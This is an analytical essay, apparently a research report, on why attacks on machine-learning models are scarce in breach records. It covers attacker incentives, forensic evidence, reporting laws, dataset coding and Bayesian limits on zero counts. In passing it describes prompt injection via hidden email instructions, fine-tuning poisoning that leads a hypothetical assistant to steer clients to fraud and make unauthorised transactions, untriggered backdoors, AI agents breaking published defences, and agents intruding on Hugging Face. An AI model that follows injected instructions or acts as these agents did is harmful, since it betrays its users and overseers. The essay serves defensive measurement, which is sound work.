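The table does not include IBM's survey percentages because the organisations classified their own cases and nobody has checked them. The percentages would put a number in the right-hand column for four of the five types.

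### Testing four explanations of the gap

Attackers may have easier methods, lack access, find few models worth attacking, or succeed without anyone noticing. More than one of these explanations can be true, but each leads to different predictions.

If few attackers target models because easier routes exist, those who do should use the simplest method that works. The phishing pages, the malware contest and Berlin's argument all fit this well. The explanation applies mainly to attackers who want something the model protects, such as an inbox or a payment. Someone who wants a copy of the model and can't break into the company may have no easier route than sending queries.

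The evidence on costs is also thin, even in newer papers. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) point out that tests of language models usually compare attacks at a fixed number of queries, although the attacks can differ by orders of magnitude in the computation they use. They propose measuring total computation instead, which would make it easier to judge whether an attack is worth the attacker's money. This measure would still leave out the cost of labour, which Berlin considers decisive.

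Limited access can explain why some attacks are rarely recorded, but not others. An outsider could try query-based evasion on about 35% of the systems in the 2023 survey, and evasion is the best documented attack. Poisoning was possible on only 6.6%, and the record contains very little of it. But extraction and membership inference were possible on about as many systems as evasion, and neither has a confirmed victim, so something else must be preventing or hiding those attacks.

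The limits on access probably come from how each company happens to use its model, rather than from a deliberate defence. Grosse and colleagues found no significant link between how much respondents knew about AI security and how far they restricted access. The limits could disappear if a company puts the same model behind a public chat window.

Few models may have been worth attacking, since just over half of the respondents in the 2023 survey had any in production. If so, real attacks should cluster where defeating a model can get an attacker money, and they do. The tax office's face check guarded refunds or payments on invoices, phishing detectors guard passwords, and the trading bot held tokens. But victims of theft complain, so the cluster might partly reflect which attacks people report.

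If attacks go unseen, anyone who examines an operator's own data should find far more than the public record contains. The phishing study is the best test of this so far, and its results matched the prediction. A search of the whole AI Incident Database returned at most eight results, while half of one company's uncertain pages from a single month yielded 100 likely cases. Attacks with visible effects should also dominate the record, and evasion and prompt injection do. Copying a model leaves the original unchanged, so extraction may go unnoticed, but the record of extraction and inversion would look much the same if hardly anyone had tried them.

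The best explanation depends on the attack. The availability of easier methods is a good explanation for why gradients are absent from phishing and malware. Lack of access probably matters most for poisoning, though the 250-document result weakens that argument for models trained on public text. For extraction and inversion, it is not yet clear from the evidence whether attackers lack interest or their attacks go undetected.

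### Language models and the 2022 conclusion

Apruzzese and colleagues claim that attackers use simple tactics, and they defend the view that companies can reasonably deal with more common threats first. Language models have affected these two claims differently.

The claim about methods looks stronger than it did in 2022. Language models accept instructions in plain words, so an attacker needs no mathematics. Neither the trading-bot theft nor the Brazilian court petition appears to have involved any mathematics.

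The claim about priorities looks weaker. It depends on attackers having an easier way to get what they want. In 2022 fooling a model usually got an attacker past one filter among several, whereas fooling an assistant with access to email or money may give the attacker either one directly. Writing a sentence is also easier than most kinds of hacking. Public chatbots lack some of the protection Facebook had, because they reply at once and in words, so anyone can keep adjusting a prompt until it works. A spammer on Facebook can't tell why a post failed. Hidden instructions in an email are harder to refine than chatbot prompts, because the sender may get only one attempt and no reply.

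The 2023 access survey can't show how many companies are exposed to prompt injection. Grosse and colleagues did not include prompt injection among the six attacks they covered, and they did not send the questionnaire to people who said they worked only with products like ChatGPT. Prompt injection requires no access to parameters or training data, only a model that reads something an outsider wrote.

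Language models might eventually undermine the claim about methods too, by doing the engineering that made sophisticated attacks expensive. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) tested whether AI agents could break published defences against adversarial examples. The strongest agent broke 14 of 51 defences taken from real research code, meaning that it reduced accuracy to less than half the normal level. The cost per defence ranged from USD 0.51 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to USD 3.74 with OpenAI's o1. Agents often failed because a defence distorted its gradients, so following them didn't produce a successful attack. Current models would probably do better. But the agents could read and run the code of every defence they attacked, which an outsider facing Facebook's spam filter could not do.

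## Why an attack can go unrecorded

An attack becomes a data point only if someone notices it, traces it to the model and reports it. The report must then reach a dataset, and a coder must label it correctly. The attack's recording probability for that dataset is the chance that all of this happens.

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) describes a hypothetical case. A financial advice firm uses another company's language model as an assistant, which reads documents from the firm's own store and can carry out transactions. Over several weeks, the assistant begins steering clients towards a fraudulent product, and eventually makes a transaction that nobody authorised. This happens because an attacker poisoned the fine-tuning data, the extra examples used to adapt a general model to a particular job.

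### Noticing that something is wrong

For the first few weeks, the firm has no obvious reason to investigate, because some clients get bad advice at any firm. Somebody will probably query the unauthorised transaction, but without that transaction the poisoning might continue for much longer.

Other attacks give even less warning. The owner of a copied model still has the original, and it works as before. A company that tests a backdoored model on 10,000 inputs without the trigger will find nothing unusual. When a fraudster gets past a filter, the filter records an approval that looks like all the others. Model inversion can look like ordinary use, because the attacker only submits records and reads the answers. Prompt injection is easy to notice when the model transfers someone's money, but much harder to notice when it forwards an email to an outsider and then answers the user's question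 correctly.

Companies also have little guidance on what to monitor. In *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready*, Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues (2024) propose a standard way to report AI security incidents. They write that it is "currently unknown" how a company with limited resources should monitor its AI systems to catch as many attacks as possible.

Average detection times are a poor guide to this problem. IBM's 2025 average of 241 days to identify and contain a breach covers breaches of every kind, but only those that somebody eventually found. If a company never learns that a competitor copied its model, the average leaves that case out, however long the copy stays in use.

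### Tracing the harm to the model

Once the advice firm has noticed the transaction, it has to find the cause. Besides poisoned training data, the cause could be a false document in the store, a hidden instruction, an update by the model's provider, or a weak permission check in ordinary software. These can look the same from outside. Dehghantanha and Homayoun also want investigators to consider the possibility that nobody attacked the system and a properly working model gave harmful answers.

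They rank the evidence by how quickly it disappears. The table gives the main kinds, starting with the shortest-lived.

| Evidence | How long it lasts | Who can usually get it |
|---|---|---|
| The model's working memory | Until the system overwrites it, often within one request | Almost nobody, without special preparation |
| The full text that the model read before answering | Until the request ends, unless someone logs it | The firm that runs the assistant |
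| Logs of requests and answers | As long as the firm keeps them, if it keeps any | The firm that runs the assistant |
| The document store | Until someone adds, removes or edits documents | The firm that runs the assistant |
| The model's parameters | Stable | The model's provider |
| Training data | Most stable | The original developer |

The evidence that lasts longest, and often explains most, is therefore the hardest for the victim to get. In the invented case, the firm can show that the document store alone doesn't reproduce the bad advice, which gives it medium confidence about what happened. The provider can link the advice to poisoned training examples with high confidence. A regulator who sees only the assistant's answers can show that they were harmful but not why, and by then the provider has updated the model. The confidence levels are also invented. Dehghantanha and Homayoun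 haven't yet tested their method on real investigations, so their work gives no estimate of how often tracing succeeds.

The evidence needed to confirm an attack depends on the type of attack. For a prompt injection, an investigator needs the exact text the model received. A firm that stored only the answers can prove that its chatbot leaked an address, but not that a prompt injection caused the leak. For evasion, the investigator needs the original input. If a bank kept the result "identity confirmed" but deleted the video, nobody can check later whether the face was a deepfake. Confirming extraction or inversion may require query logs from many accounts, and even complete logs may not prove that an attack took place.

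Poisoning is difficult to prove even for someone who has the training data. According to *FALC* (2026), a research agenda for AI forensics, no forensic technique can predict how a particular change would affect the outcome of training. An investigator could find suspicious examples in the data and still struggle to show that they caused the model's behaviour. Researchers have developed methods to explain why a model gave a certain answer, but *FALC* adds that nobody has evaluated them as forensic evidence.

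Running the same request again may not show what happened either, because language models often choose their words partly at random and the provider may have changed the model since the incident. Dehghantanha and Homayoun want a verifiable, timestamped record that links each behaviour to the exact version and settings that produced it. Without one, an outside investigator has to assume that the model being tested is the one that caused the harm.

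The evidence was similarly split after the Hugging Face intrusion. Hugging Face could not tell whose agents had broken in until OpenAI came forward.

### Which laws require a report

Bieringer and colleagues know of no established procedure for reporting AI security incidents. Several laws require reports of some incidents, each under its own conditions.

| Rule | Who must report | Trigger | State in mid-November 2026 |
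|---|---|---|---|
| Personal-data breach laws, such as the EU's GDPR | Organisations that hold personal data | Someone discloses, loses or alters personal data | In force |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | A serious incident | Applies, but the high-risk rules start in December 2027 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, the most computationally expensive to train | A critical safety incident | In force |
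| CIRCIA, for US critical infrastructure | Larger organisations in 16 sectors, and some smaller ones | A substantial cyber incident | Not in force; the White House is reviewing the final rule |
| MITRE's AI Incident Sharing | Nobody; the scheme is voluntary | An attack or accident involving an AI system | Running |

Personal-data laws would cover a chatbot that prints customers' addresses, and usually an inversion attack that reveals who was in a hospital's training data. They would not normally cover a copied model or a deepfake that gets a fraudulent invoice approved, unless personal data was also affected.

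The EU AI Act covers more than personal data. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025) explains that Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the Act as amended in July 2026. Most of the Act, including Article 73, applies from 2 August 2026, but the rules that decide which systems are high-risk start later, on 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as machinery and toys. Until then, Article 73 probably has little practical effect.

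Dehghantanha and Homayoun expect the Act to improve investigations because it will require high-risk systems to log events automatically and firms that use such systems to tell the provider about serious incidents. Both duties are in the part of the Act that has been postponed, so the evidence they would produce is delayed too.

Even after 2027, the Act's reporting duty will miss many attacks on models because it won't cover many of the usual targets of evasion. The Act's list of sensitive biometric uses leaves out face checks used only to confirm that people are who they claim to be. The check that fraudsters fooled at the Chinese tax office seems to have been of this kind. The entry on credit scoring leaves out systems that detect financial fraud, and spam filters aren't listed.

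A separate part of the Act has applied since August 2025 to companies that develop general-purpose models. Bieringer and colleagues point out that it requires reports of serious incidents and possible corrective measures. This could lead to reports of attacks on the largest models, but this part of the Act places no duty on a shop whose chatbot runs on one of them.

California's law is also aimed at model developers. Its text, on the legal research site Counsel Stack, requires a frontier developer to report "any critical safety incident" involving its models. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), developers have 15 days from discovery, or less if someone is at imminent risk of death or injury. Members of the public can also report incidents, according to the bill's summary on the law firm Sidley's website.

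The California State Assembly's analysis describes the reporting scheme as a way to track severe or high-risk events. It gives the law's threshold for catastrophic risk as more than 50 deaths or USD 1 billion in damage. A critical safety incident doesn't have to reach that threshold, but the threshold suggests that the law is aimed at very large harms. The USD 200,000 theft through the Grok-linked trading bot was 0.02% of the damage threshold, and xAI would probably not have had to report it.

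The widest reporting duty in the United States, set by the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), has not yet taken effect. The act became law in 2022 but first needs a detailed rule from the cybersecurity agency CISA. CISA sent the final rule to the White House on 1 October 2026, and MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form as CIRCIA Rule Awaits White House Review* (2026) lists it as pending on 11 November. For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report to CISA, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*. Frank Balonis of the software company Kiteworks told the magazine that about 316,000 organisations would have to comply under the proposed rule.

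National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) describes which incidents organisations are expected to have to report. An incident would have to actually jeopardise a system or its information and be substantial, for example by seriously disrupting operations. A prompt injection that exposed a hospital's patient records could qualify, but a bank probably wouldn't have to report a single fooled face check. Organisations would have 72 hours to report from when they reasonably believe such an incident has occurred, so they would have no deadline for an attack they didn't notice.

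### From a report to a public dataset

An organisation can report an attack without any researcher seeing the report. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that California exempts incident reports from its public records law, although officials may share them with the legislature and other government bodies. Companies that report to CISA voluntarily can ask for protection from disclosure. These rules probably encourage companies to report, but they keep individual cases out of public datasets.

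Bieringer and colleagues compared nine databases that researchers use, as of July 2026. Six draw on media articles, and three accept reports from registered users. Those three record how to reproduce their entries, which suggests that they mainly collect weaknesses found by testers rather than attacks described by victims. Only one database, compiled by Grosse and several colleagues, uses anonymous reports. It has 32 entries, while the OECD's monitor has more than 16,600. Bieringer and colleagues expect databases to rely less on the media once reporting becomes mandatory.

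Voluntary sharing is meant to fill part of the gap. MITRE (2024) worked with more than 15 companies to set up its incident-sharing scheme. In IT Brew's *MITRE debuts AI incident-sharing initiative* (2024), MITRE's Christina Liaghati presents the scheme as a response to the shortage of data on how AI systems are "attacked in the wild". MITRE says each report can cover the affected system and its users, the attacker, and how the victim detected the incident. These details would help answer several of the questions above. When Cunningham and Dotter reviewed the wider project in May 2026, they listed new ways to submit cases and a first rapid response report on an emerging incident, but did not say how many incidents members had shared.

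Paperwork may also discourage companies from reporting attacks. Early reviewers of Bieringer and colleagues' form called it bureaucratic and said it asked for information that the person reporting might not know, or that a company might not want to share with outsiders.

### Giving the attack the right label

Even when an attack on a model reaches a dataset, it may not be recorded as one, because many coding schemes, including VERIS, have no category for such attacks. CISA's new reporting form, introduced in November 2026, might have the same problem. According to Infosecurity Magazine, CISA asks on the form whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking or an insider, and records the attacker's actions using ATT&CK, which covers network intrusions. A victim of prompt injection would probably choose "hacking", and an analyst would then learn that a model was involved only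 if the victim mentioned it in the written description.

Bieringer and colleagues have designed categories specifically for AI, and the European standards body ETSI has adopted their proposal as the basis for a reporting standard. To test the categories, three of the researchers independently tagged five incidents from existing databases. They measured agreement by dividing the number of tags the coders shared by the number that any of them used. The average was 0.71, which is what two coders would score if they each chose six tags and had five in common. Agreement with ChatGPT was lower, at about 0.55.

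This is a good result for a new scheme, but the test was small and the coders had helped design the categories. Clerks at an insurance company would probably agree less. High agreement also doesn't prove that a label is right, since three coders can make the same mistake. The definition would leave out some attacks, because it requires harm as well as an effect on the AI system. A backdoor that nobody has triggered yet would pass the four tests of the counting rule, since the model has changed, but it might not count as an incident under this definition.

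### Multiplying the steps

Some attacks drop out at each step, so the probability that an attack is recorded falls quickly. The figures below are invented. To keep the arithmetic short, the third step combines reporting an attack with the report reaching the dataset.

| Step | Chance of passing | Attacks left out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone notices the attack | 0.5 | 500 |
| Someone traces it to the model | 0.4 | 200 |
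| Someone reports it, and the report reaches the dataset | 0.5 | 100 |
| A coder labels it correctly | 0.5 | 50 |

The probability that an attack is recorded is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05, so the dataset contains one attack in 20. No single step is especially unlikely to succeed, but an attack is recorded only if all four do. Even if each step had a 90% chance of success, the dataset would miss about a third of the attacks, because 0.9⁴ is about 0.66.

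Improving a single step has a limited effect. Perfect coding alone would raise the probability that an attack is recorded from 0.05 to 0.10. Perfect tracing alone would raise it to 0.125, which would still leave seven out of eight attacks unrecorded.

The figures would also differ between types of attack. If owners noticed only one in 20 cases of model extraction, and the other steps stayed the same, the recording probability for extraction would be 0.005. A dataset could then contain ten times as many cases of evasion as of extraction, even if the two were equally common.

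### Reasons to hide an attack, and reasons to publicise it

A company that has lost money because someone fooled its model may keep quiet to avoid worrying its customers or teaching other criminals the trick. But it may not be able to keep a large loss secret, because such a loss tends to involve auditors, insurers and police, and the victims may complain in public. The tax office fraud, for example, became public.

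Large losses also affect the calculation because they make several steps easier at once. Suppose half of the 1,000 attacks are large and half are small.

| Size of attack | Noticed | Traced | Reported | Coded | Recording probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.28 |
| Small | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.0005 |

The average chances for the four steps are still 0.5, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.5, but the dataset would now contain about 142 attacks instead of 50, nearly all of them large. Multiplying the plain averages gives the wrong answer because the attacks that people notice are mostly large, and people trace and report large attacks more often. The chance for each step has to be calculated only for attacks that passed the previous step. If real attacks follow this pattern, the absence of very large losses from the public record is better evidence that none happened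 than a single figure of 0.05 would suggest, but the record provides almost no evidence about small losses.

Some people have good reasons to publicise attacks. Hugging Face and Epoch AI published accounts of what AI agents had done to them, which helped others prepare. Security companies gain customers when the public hears about a new threat, and journalists know that readers are interested in AI. A breached company might also find it less embarrassing to blame the breach on a sophisticated attack against its AI than on an old server that nobody had updated.

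These incentives can put false cases into the record. A dataset built from press releases and news articles could contain errors like the mistaken answers in the 2022 survey by Grosse and colleagues. Suppose the dataset holds the 50 correctly recorded attacks from the first example and 10,000 ordinary incidents, and coders wrongly label 0.5% of the ordinary incidents, or 50, as attacks on models. The dataset would then show 100 attacks, half of them false, and still miss 950 real ones.

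## How much a low or zero count proves

A dataset that misses most attacks can still be evidence of how many there were. The more likely you were to find something if it were there, the stronger the evidence against it when you don't. If you look at an empty table and see no keys, there are none on it, but if you glance into a dark garage and see none, they could easily be there. The saying "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is roughly right only when you would probably have missed the thing anyway.

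### Bayes' rule and the likelihood ratio

Bayes' rule makes the principle exact. Let H be the claim that attacks happened at some stated rate, and Z the observation that a dataset contains none. Then

P(H | Z) = P(Z | H) × P(H) / P(Z).

P(H) is the probability of the claim before anyone looks at the data, called the prior, and P(H | Z) is its probability afterwards. P(Z | H) is the chance of seeing a zero if the claim is true. The same rule holds for the rival claim that there were no attacks. Dividing one equation by the other removes P(Z):

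P(none | Z) / P(H | Z) = [P(none) / P(H)] × [P(Z | none) / P(Z | H)].

The last bracket is the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the zero favours "none" over H. If there were no attacks, the probability that the dataset shows zero is 1, leaving aside mislabelled cases. If there were attacks, that probability is 1 − d, where d is the chance that at least one would appear in the dataset. The ratio is therefore 1 / (1 − d).

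If d is 0.95, a zero multiplies the odds of "none" by 20. If d is 0.5, it doubles them. If d is 0, it leaves them unchanged, and only then is the slogan strictly true. The multiplier is never below 1, so a zero is never evidence that attacks happened.

An essay on the website Read the Sequences applies this to gaps in the fossil record. If two living species share an ancestor, intermediate creatures probably existed, but few animals become fossils. Suppose palaeontologists had a 1% chance of finding an intermediate by now. Their failure to find one is evidence against a shared ancestor, but with a likelihood ratio of about 1.01, it is too weak to justify changing one's mind.

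Brewer suggests in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?* that probability doesn't cover the whole subject. Scientists who study the distant past use missing evidence even when they didn't much expect to find any, and Brewer defends the practice because it gives them a way to investigate related hypotheses. For breach data, the obvious related hypothesis is that the dataset could have recorded an attack. A zero is worth investigating to test that hypothesis, but this doesn't make the zero itself stronger evidence that no attacks happened.

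### The medical version

Doctors often call a trial "negative" if it finds no statistically significant difference between two treatments. Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, object that such a trial has usually failed to show a difference rather than shown that there is none. They describe a trial of two treatments for bleeding veins that enrolled 100 patients, although a calculation had suggested that it needed 1,800. If the treatments differed by a worthwhile amount, the trial had only a 5% chance of a significant result.

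By convention, a test gives a significant result 5% of the time when there is no difference. This trial also had only a 5% chance of detecting the difference if there was one, so a non-significant result was 95% likely either way. The likelihood ratio was therefore 1, which means the result was no evidence for or against a difference. The investigators nevertheless concluded that the treatments were equally effective. A trial with a 90% chance of detecting the difference would have had a ratio of 0.95 / 0.10, or 9.5.

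Small trials can still be useful when combined. Altman and Bland cite an overview of 24 trials of drugs that dissolve blood clots after a heart attack. Only five of the trials were statistically significant on their own, but all 24 together showed a 22% reduction in deaths. Combining them helped because each trial provided some evidence, so the same method would not help with datasets that can't record an attack at all.

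When someone reports "no evidence", Altman and Bland would first ask whether that means no information. Verizon's report probably has no information on attacks on models, since the team doesn't seem to have counted them. The calculations below therefore use a hypothetical zero.

### The rule of three

If there are data, a range of values compatible with them is more useful than only "none found". In *Confidence intervals illuminate absence of evidence* (2004), Altman and Bland criticise a trial that declared adenoid surgery ineffective, even though the trial's results were compatible with a fall of 18 percentage points in the risk of further ear infections.

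For a count of zero, the top of the range is easy to find. If each case has the same probability p of being an attack, and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing none in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained this "rule of three" to doctors in 1983. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend it for more than 30 cases, though even with 20 it gives an upper limit of 15%, close to the exact 14%. They applied it to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb from an injured blood vessel. The upper limit on the risk ranged from 0.4% to 12%, depending on the series.

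If 22,000 breaches included no attack on a model, and the dataset would have shown every such attack, the upper limit on the rate of these attacks is 3/22,000, or 0.014% of breaches.

This limit is the highest rate that is reasonably consistent with a count of zero, and the most likely rate is lower. Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, suggest 2/(5n) as a best estimate, which would be 0.0018% here. They also warn that multiplying several worst-case limits together makes the result increasingly pessimistic.

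A best estimate should also take account of what people knew beforehand. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses an example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand about a dye used in X-ray imaging. The old dye caused a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and a new one caused none in its first 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8%, twelve times the old dye's risk. But if doctors had expected the new dye to be about as risky as the old one, and had been 95% sure that its risk was below 0.75%, then after the 167 patients they could be 95% sure that it was below 0.11%.

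Statisticians who want to avoid such judgements often start from a prior meant to be neutral. Winkler and colleagues found that different "neutral" priors give very different answers when the count is zero. The usual ones also assign a 50% chance that more than half of all breaches are attacks on models, and nobody thinks the share is that high.

The upper limit isn't always the cautious choice either. Smith's newborn daughter Casey was the first baby to test positive in a trial screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Her doctors needed to know how likely the result was to be false. With the rule of three's upper limit for false positives, the chance that she had the disorder was 1.8%, about a third of the 5.3% given by Winkler and colleagues' best estimate. An analyst who sees a dataset's first record of model extraction could likewise dismiss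 a real case by assuming the highest rate of coding errors that the earlier records allow.

### Allowing for attacks that the dataset misses

The limit of 0.014% holds only if every attack appears in the dataset. If only a fraction r of them do, the limit becomes 3/(n × r). If r is 0.05, the recording probability invented for the previous section, the limit rises to 0.27%, or about 60 of the 22,000 breaches.

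The last column below gives the chance of a zero if 1% of the breaches, or 220, were really attacks on models.

| Recording probability | Upper limit | Attacks expected in the dataset at 1% | Chance of a zero at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.014% | 220 | Practically none |
| 0.05 | 0.27% | 11 | 0.00002 |
| 0.005 | 2.7% | 1.1 | 0.33 |
| 0.0005 | 27% | 0.11 | 0.90 |

If the dataset records only 1 attack in 20 (a probability of 0.05), a count of zero would still be overwhelming evidence against attacks on models making up 1% of breaches. It would be much weaker evidence against lower rates. If the rate were 0.1%, we would expect only about one attack in the dataset, and we would see none a third of the time.

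If attacks were common, even a poor recording process would probably catch a few in 22,000 cases, so it isn't enough to object that most attacks go unrecorded.

### A dataset that may be blind

The stronger objection is that the dataset may have no way to record these attacks at all. An average recording probability of 0.05 could mean that every attack has a 5% chance of appearing, or that we don't know whether the dataset catches 10% of attacks or none and consider both equally likely. At an attack rate of 1%, the chance of a zero count is about 0.00002 in the first case and about 0.5 in the second.

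Let b be the probability that the dataset is blind, and q the chance of a zero if it isn't. Then

likelihood ratio = 1 / (b + (1 − b)q).

However small q becomes, the ratio can't exceed 1/b. With an even chance of blindness, a zero is at most twice as likely under "none" as under "1%". Someone who began with a 20% probability for "1%" and 80% for "none" should now give "1%" a probability of

(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 1) = 11%.

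The table gives the result for other values of b, and for someone who began at 80%, perhaps because they trusted IBM's survey.

| Chance that the dataset is blind | Likelihood ratio | "1%", starting from 20% | "1%", starting from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 60,000 | 0.0004% | 0.007% |
| 1% | 100 | 0.2% | 4% |
| 10% | 10 | 2% | 29% |
| 50% | 2 | 11% | 67% |
| 100% | 1 | 20% | 80% |

More data of the same kind won't help much. If Verizon collected 220,000 breaches with the same forms and codes and still found nothing, the ratio would still be 2. It would also stay at 2 after ten such editions in a row, because a coding scheme that can't record attacks would miss them every year. A different dataset, with an independent 50% chance of being unable to record attacks, would raise the ratio to 4 and lower the 11% to about 6%.

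A reader would therefore learn more from studying the coding rules than from any number of extra breaches, if doing so lowered b, the probability that the dataset is blind, from 50% to 10%.

### Why one case can be more reassuring than none

A single genuine record would prove that the dataset can capture attacks on machine learning, so finding exactly one would be much stronger evidence of a low rate than finding none. Suppose there is an even chance that the dataset can't capture these attacks. If it can, a rate of 1% should produce 11 records and a rate of 0.1% about one. Zero records would then favour the lower rate by a ratio of only 1.3, while exactly one genuine record would favour it by about 2,000.

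A count of one would thus be much better evidence that attacks were rare than a count of zero. This assumes the recording probability is about 0.05 once blindness is ruled out. If it were 0.005, a rate of 1% would produce about one record, so a count of one would fit that rate very well.

For a low count above zero, a larger number replaces the 3 in the rule of three. The table uses 22,000 breaches and a recording probability of 0.05.

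| Attacks in the dataset | Number in place of 3 | Upper limit on breaches that were attacks on models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 60 (0.27%) |
| 1 | 4.7 | 95 (0.43%) |
| 3 | 7.8 | 155 (0.70%) |
| 10 | 17.0 | 340 (1.5%) |

Ten records would look like a tiny number in a study of this size, but they would be compatible with more than 300 attacks.

### Campaigns with many victims

The rule of three requires independent cases, and breaches often aren't independent. One group of attackers may use the same flaw against hundreds of organisations, and Verizon's dataset probably includes many sets of victims like this because Verizon collects data on extortion campaigns in bulk.

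In an extreme case, the 22,000 breaches would come from 220 campaigns with 100 victims each, and every victim in a campaign would have suffered the same kind of attack. There would then be only 220 independent cases. The result also depends on whether the attack on each victim in a campaign has a separate chance of being recorded correctly. It might not if one contributor supplied all 100 records in a format without a field for AI.

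| Assumption | Upper limit | Chance of a zero at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 22,000 independent breaches | 0.27% | 0.00002 |
| 220 campaigns; each victim has its own 5% chance of a correct record | 1.4% | 0.11 |
| 220 campaigns; a 5% chance that the dataset labels the whole campaign correctly | 27% | 0.90 |

Real data will fall between the top and bottom rows. A customer who tricks one shop's chatbot is probably an isolated case. A flaw in an assistant that thousands of companies use, like the one Aim Labs demonstrated in Microsoft's Copilot, could produce a very large cluster of breaches. We could learn little about how often such clusters occur from one year without any, even if that year's dataset held thousands of breaches.

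### Attacks that are not breaches

These limits apply only to breaches. For attacks that disclose no data, apparently including the Chinese tax office fraud, d is 0 and the likelihood ratio is 1, however many breaches the dataset contains.

Turning a limit on breaches into a limit on attacks requires knowing what share of attacks lead to a breach. If the share were one in five, as in the invented country at the start, 60 breaches would correspond to 300 attacks, but if it were one in 100, they would correspond to 6,000. Nobody has measured this share, and it surely differs between evasion and prompt injection.

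### Can any data refute the alarm?

A sceptic could reply that this reasoning makes any warning impossible to refute, because whenever a search finds nothing, the person who gave the warning can say that the dataset could not have shown the problem.

Herley (2016) argues in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that observations can show that a system is insecure, but not that an arbitrary system is secure. It follows that nobody can disprove the claim that a particular defence is necessary. Herley writes that "once we go wrong we stay wrong", and so defences accumulate.

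A claim about prevalence can be refuted because it specifies a rate, a population and a period, whereas a claim like "companies must protect their models against poisoning" may be impossible to refute. For example, several kinds of data could count against the claim that at least 1% of last year's breaches were attacks on models.

A small, careful audit would be the most direct test. Investigators could choose 300 of the year's breaches at random, obtain complete logs of what any models involved had read and written, and have specialists examine every case. If the specialists would recognise any attack and found none, the upper limit on the share of breaches involving one would be 1%. Finding none would be about 20 times as likely if there were no attacks as if 1% of breaches involved one, so it would reduce a 20% prior for the 1% rate to about 1%. The 22,000 breaches reduced the same prior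 only to 11%, because there was an even chance that the data would miss every attack. If the specialists could recognise only 80% of attacks, they would need to examine 375 breaches for the same result.

It matters that the sample is random and includes the difficult cases. In *When Zero Defectives Appear in a Sample*, Wright (1990) shows that if a sample from a finite population contains no defectives, confidence that the whole population contains none can't exceed the fraction sampled. Verizon knows the specific kind of asset in 43% of its breaches. Even if those were a random sample and analysts found no attacks among them, they could be at most 43% confident that there were none in the full dataset. They could still set a low upper limit on the rate of attacks, which is usually more useful.

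Researchers could also test directly whether Verizon's data collection can register attacks on models. They could write up a few dozen invented cases, mixing prompt injections with ordinary intrusions, and send them through the contributors' forms and Verizon's conversion process. A later count of zero would be much stronger evidence if the injections came out correctly labelled, but worthless if none did, and then no one could use Verizon's data to disprove the alarm. This would test only how cases are recorded and converted. To learn whether companies notice attacks and trace them to the model, testers would have to attack live systems with the owners' permission but without warning the staff who monitor them.

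Existing records could also help if they described the AI systems involved. Suppose investigators had examined a chatbot in detail in each of 500 recorded breaches, and had traced every breach to a stolen password or a server left open. That would be strong evidence that attacks on the chatbots themselves were uncommon among such breaches. Records that name only a ransomware group would also show zero attacks on models, but they would provide no comparable evidence.

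Anyone who believes in the 1% rate should say before such a study what result would change their mind. They can't raise the chance of blindness afterwards as high as they need to keep believing the claim. In the example with an even chance of blindness and a 20% prior, a zero raises the probability that the dataset is blind only from 50% to 56% under Bayes' rule.

Gaps in the data are also a poor explanation for a low or zero count when the alleged attacks would have been conspicuous. Geer (2015) recalls a 2008 talk in which he imagined a member of the public telling security experts that if their predicted digital disaster were likely, "it would have happened by now". As a claim about the past, this is somewhat persuasive, because few people would overlook a disaster that large. The invented recording probabilities in the previous section were 0.28 for large attacks and 0.0005 for small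 ones. If a dataset with those probabilities contained no attacks, the 95% upper limits on the number that had actually occurred would be about nine large attacks and 6,000 small ones.

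## What the past record says about future attacks

How well breach data can be used to estimate past attacks depends on how completely it records them. Forecasting future attacks from that estimate is a separate step, which depends on whether conditions stay the same. For example, if a village had no cars in 1900, a perfect crime register would have correctly shown no car thefts that year. It would still have been a poor guide to car theft in 1950, after villagers had started driving.

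### Exposure, attempts and success

The expected number of successful attacks in a year is

N × a × s,

where N is the number of exposed systems, a the average number of attempts on each system in a year, and s the share of attempts that succeed. Suppose there are 10,000 exposed systems, attackers make 0.01 attempts per system, and one attempt in ten succeeds. That gives 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 10 successful attacks a year. If the number of systems triples and attackers make four times as many attempts on each, the result is 30,000 × 0.04 × 0.1 = 120. Attackers haven't become more skilful and no defence has got worse. To keep the total at ten, defenders would have to cut the success rate from one in 10 to one in 120.

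A dataset that records one attack in 20 would contain, on average, 0.5 attacks from the first year and 6 from the second. The chance of it containing none would be about 61% for the first year but only about 0.25% for the second. Someone who saw none in the first year and predicted none in the second would almost certainly be wrong.

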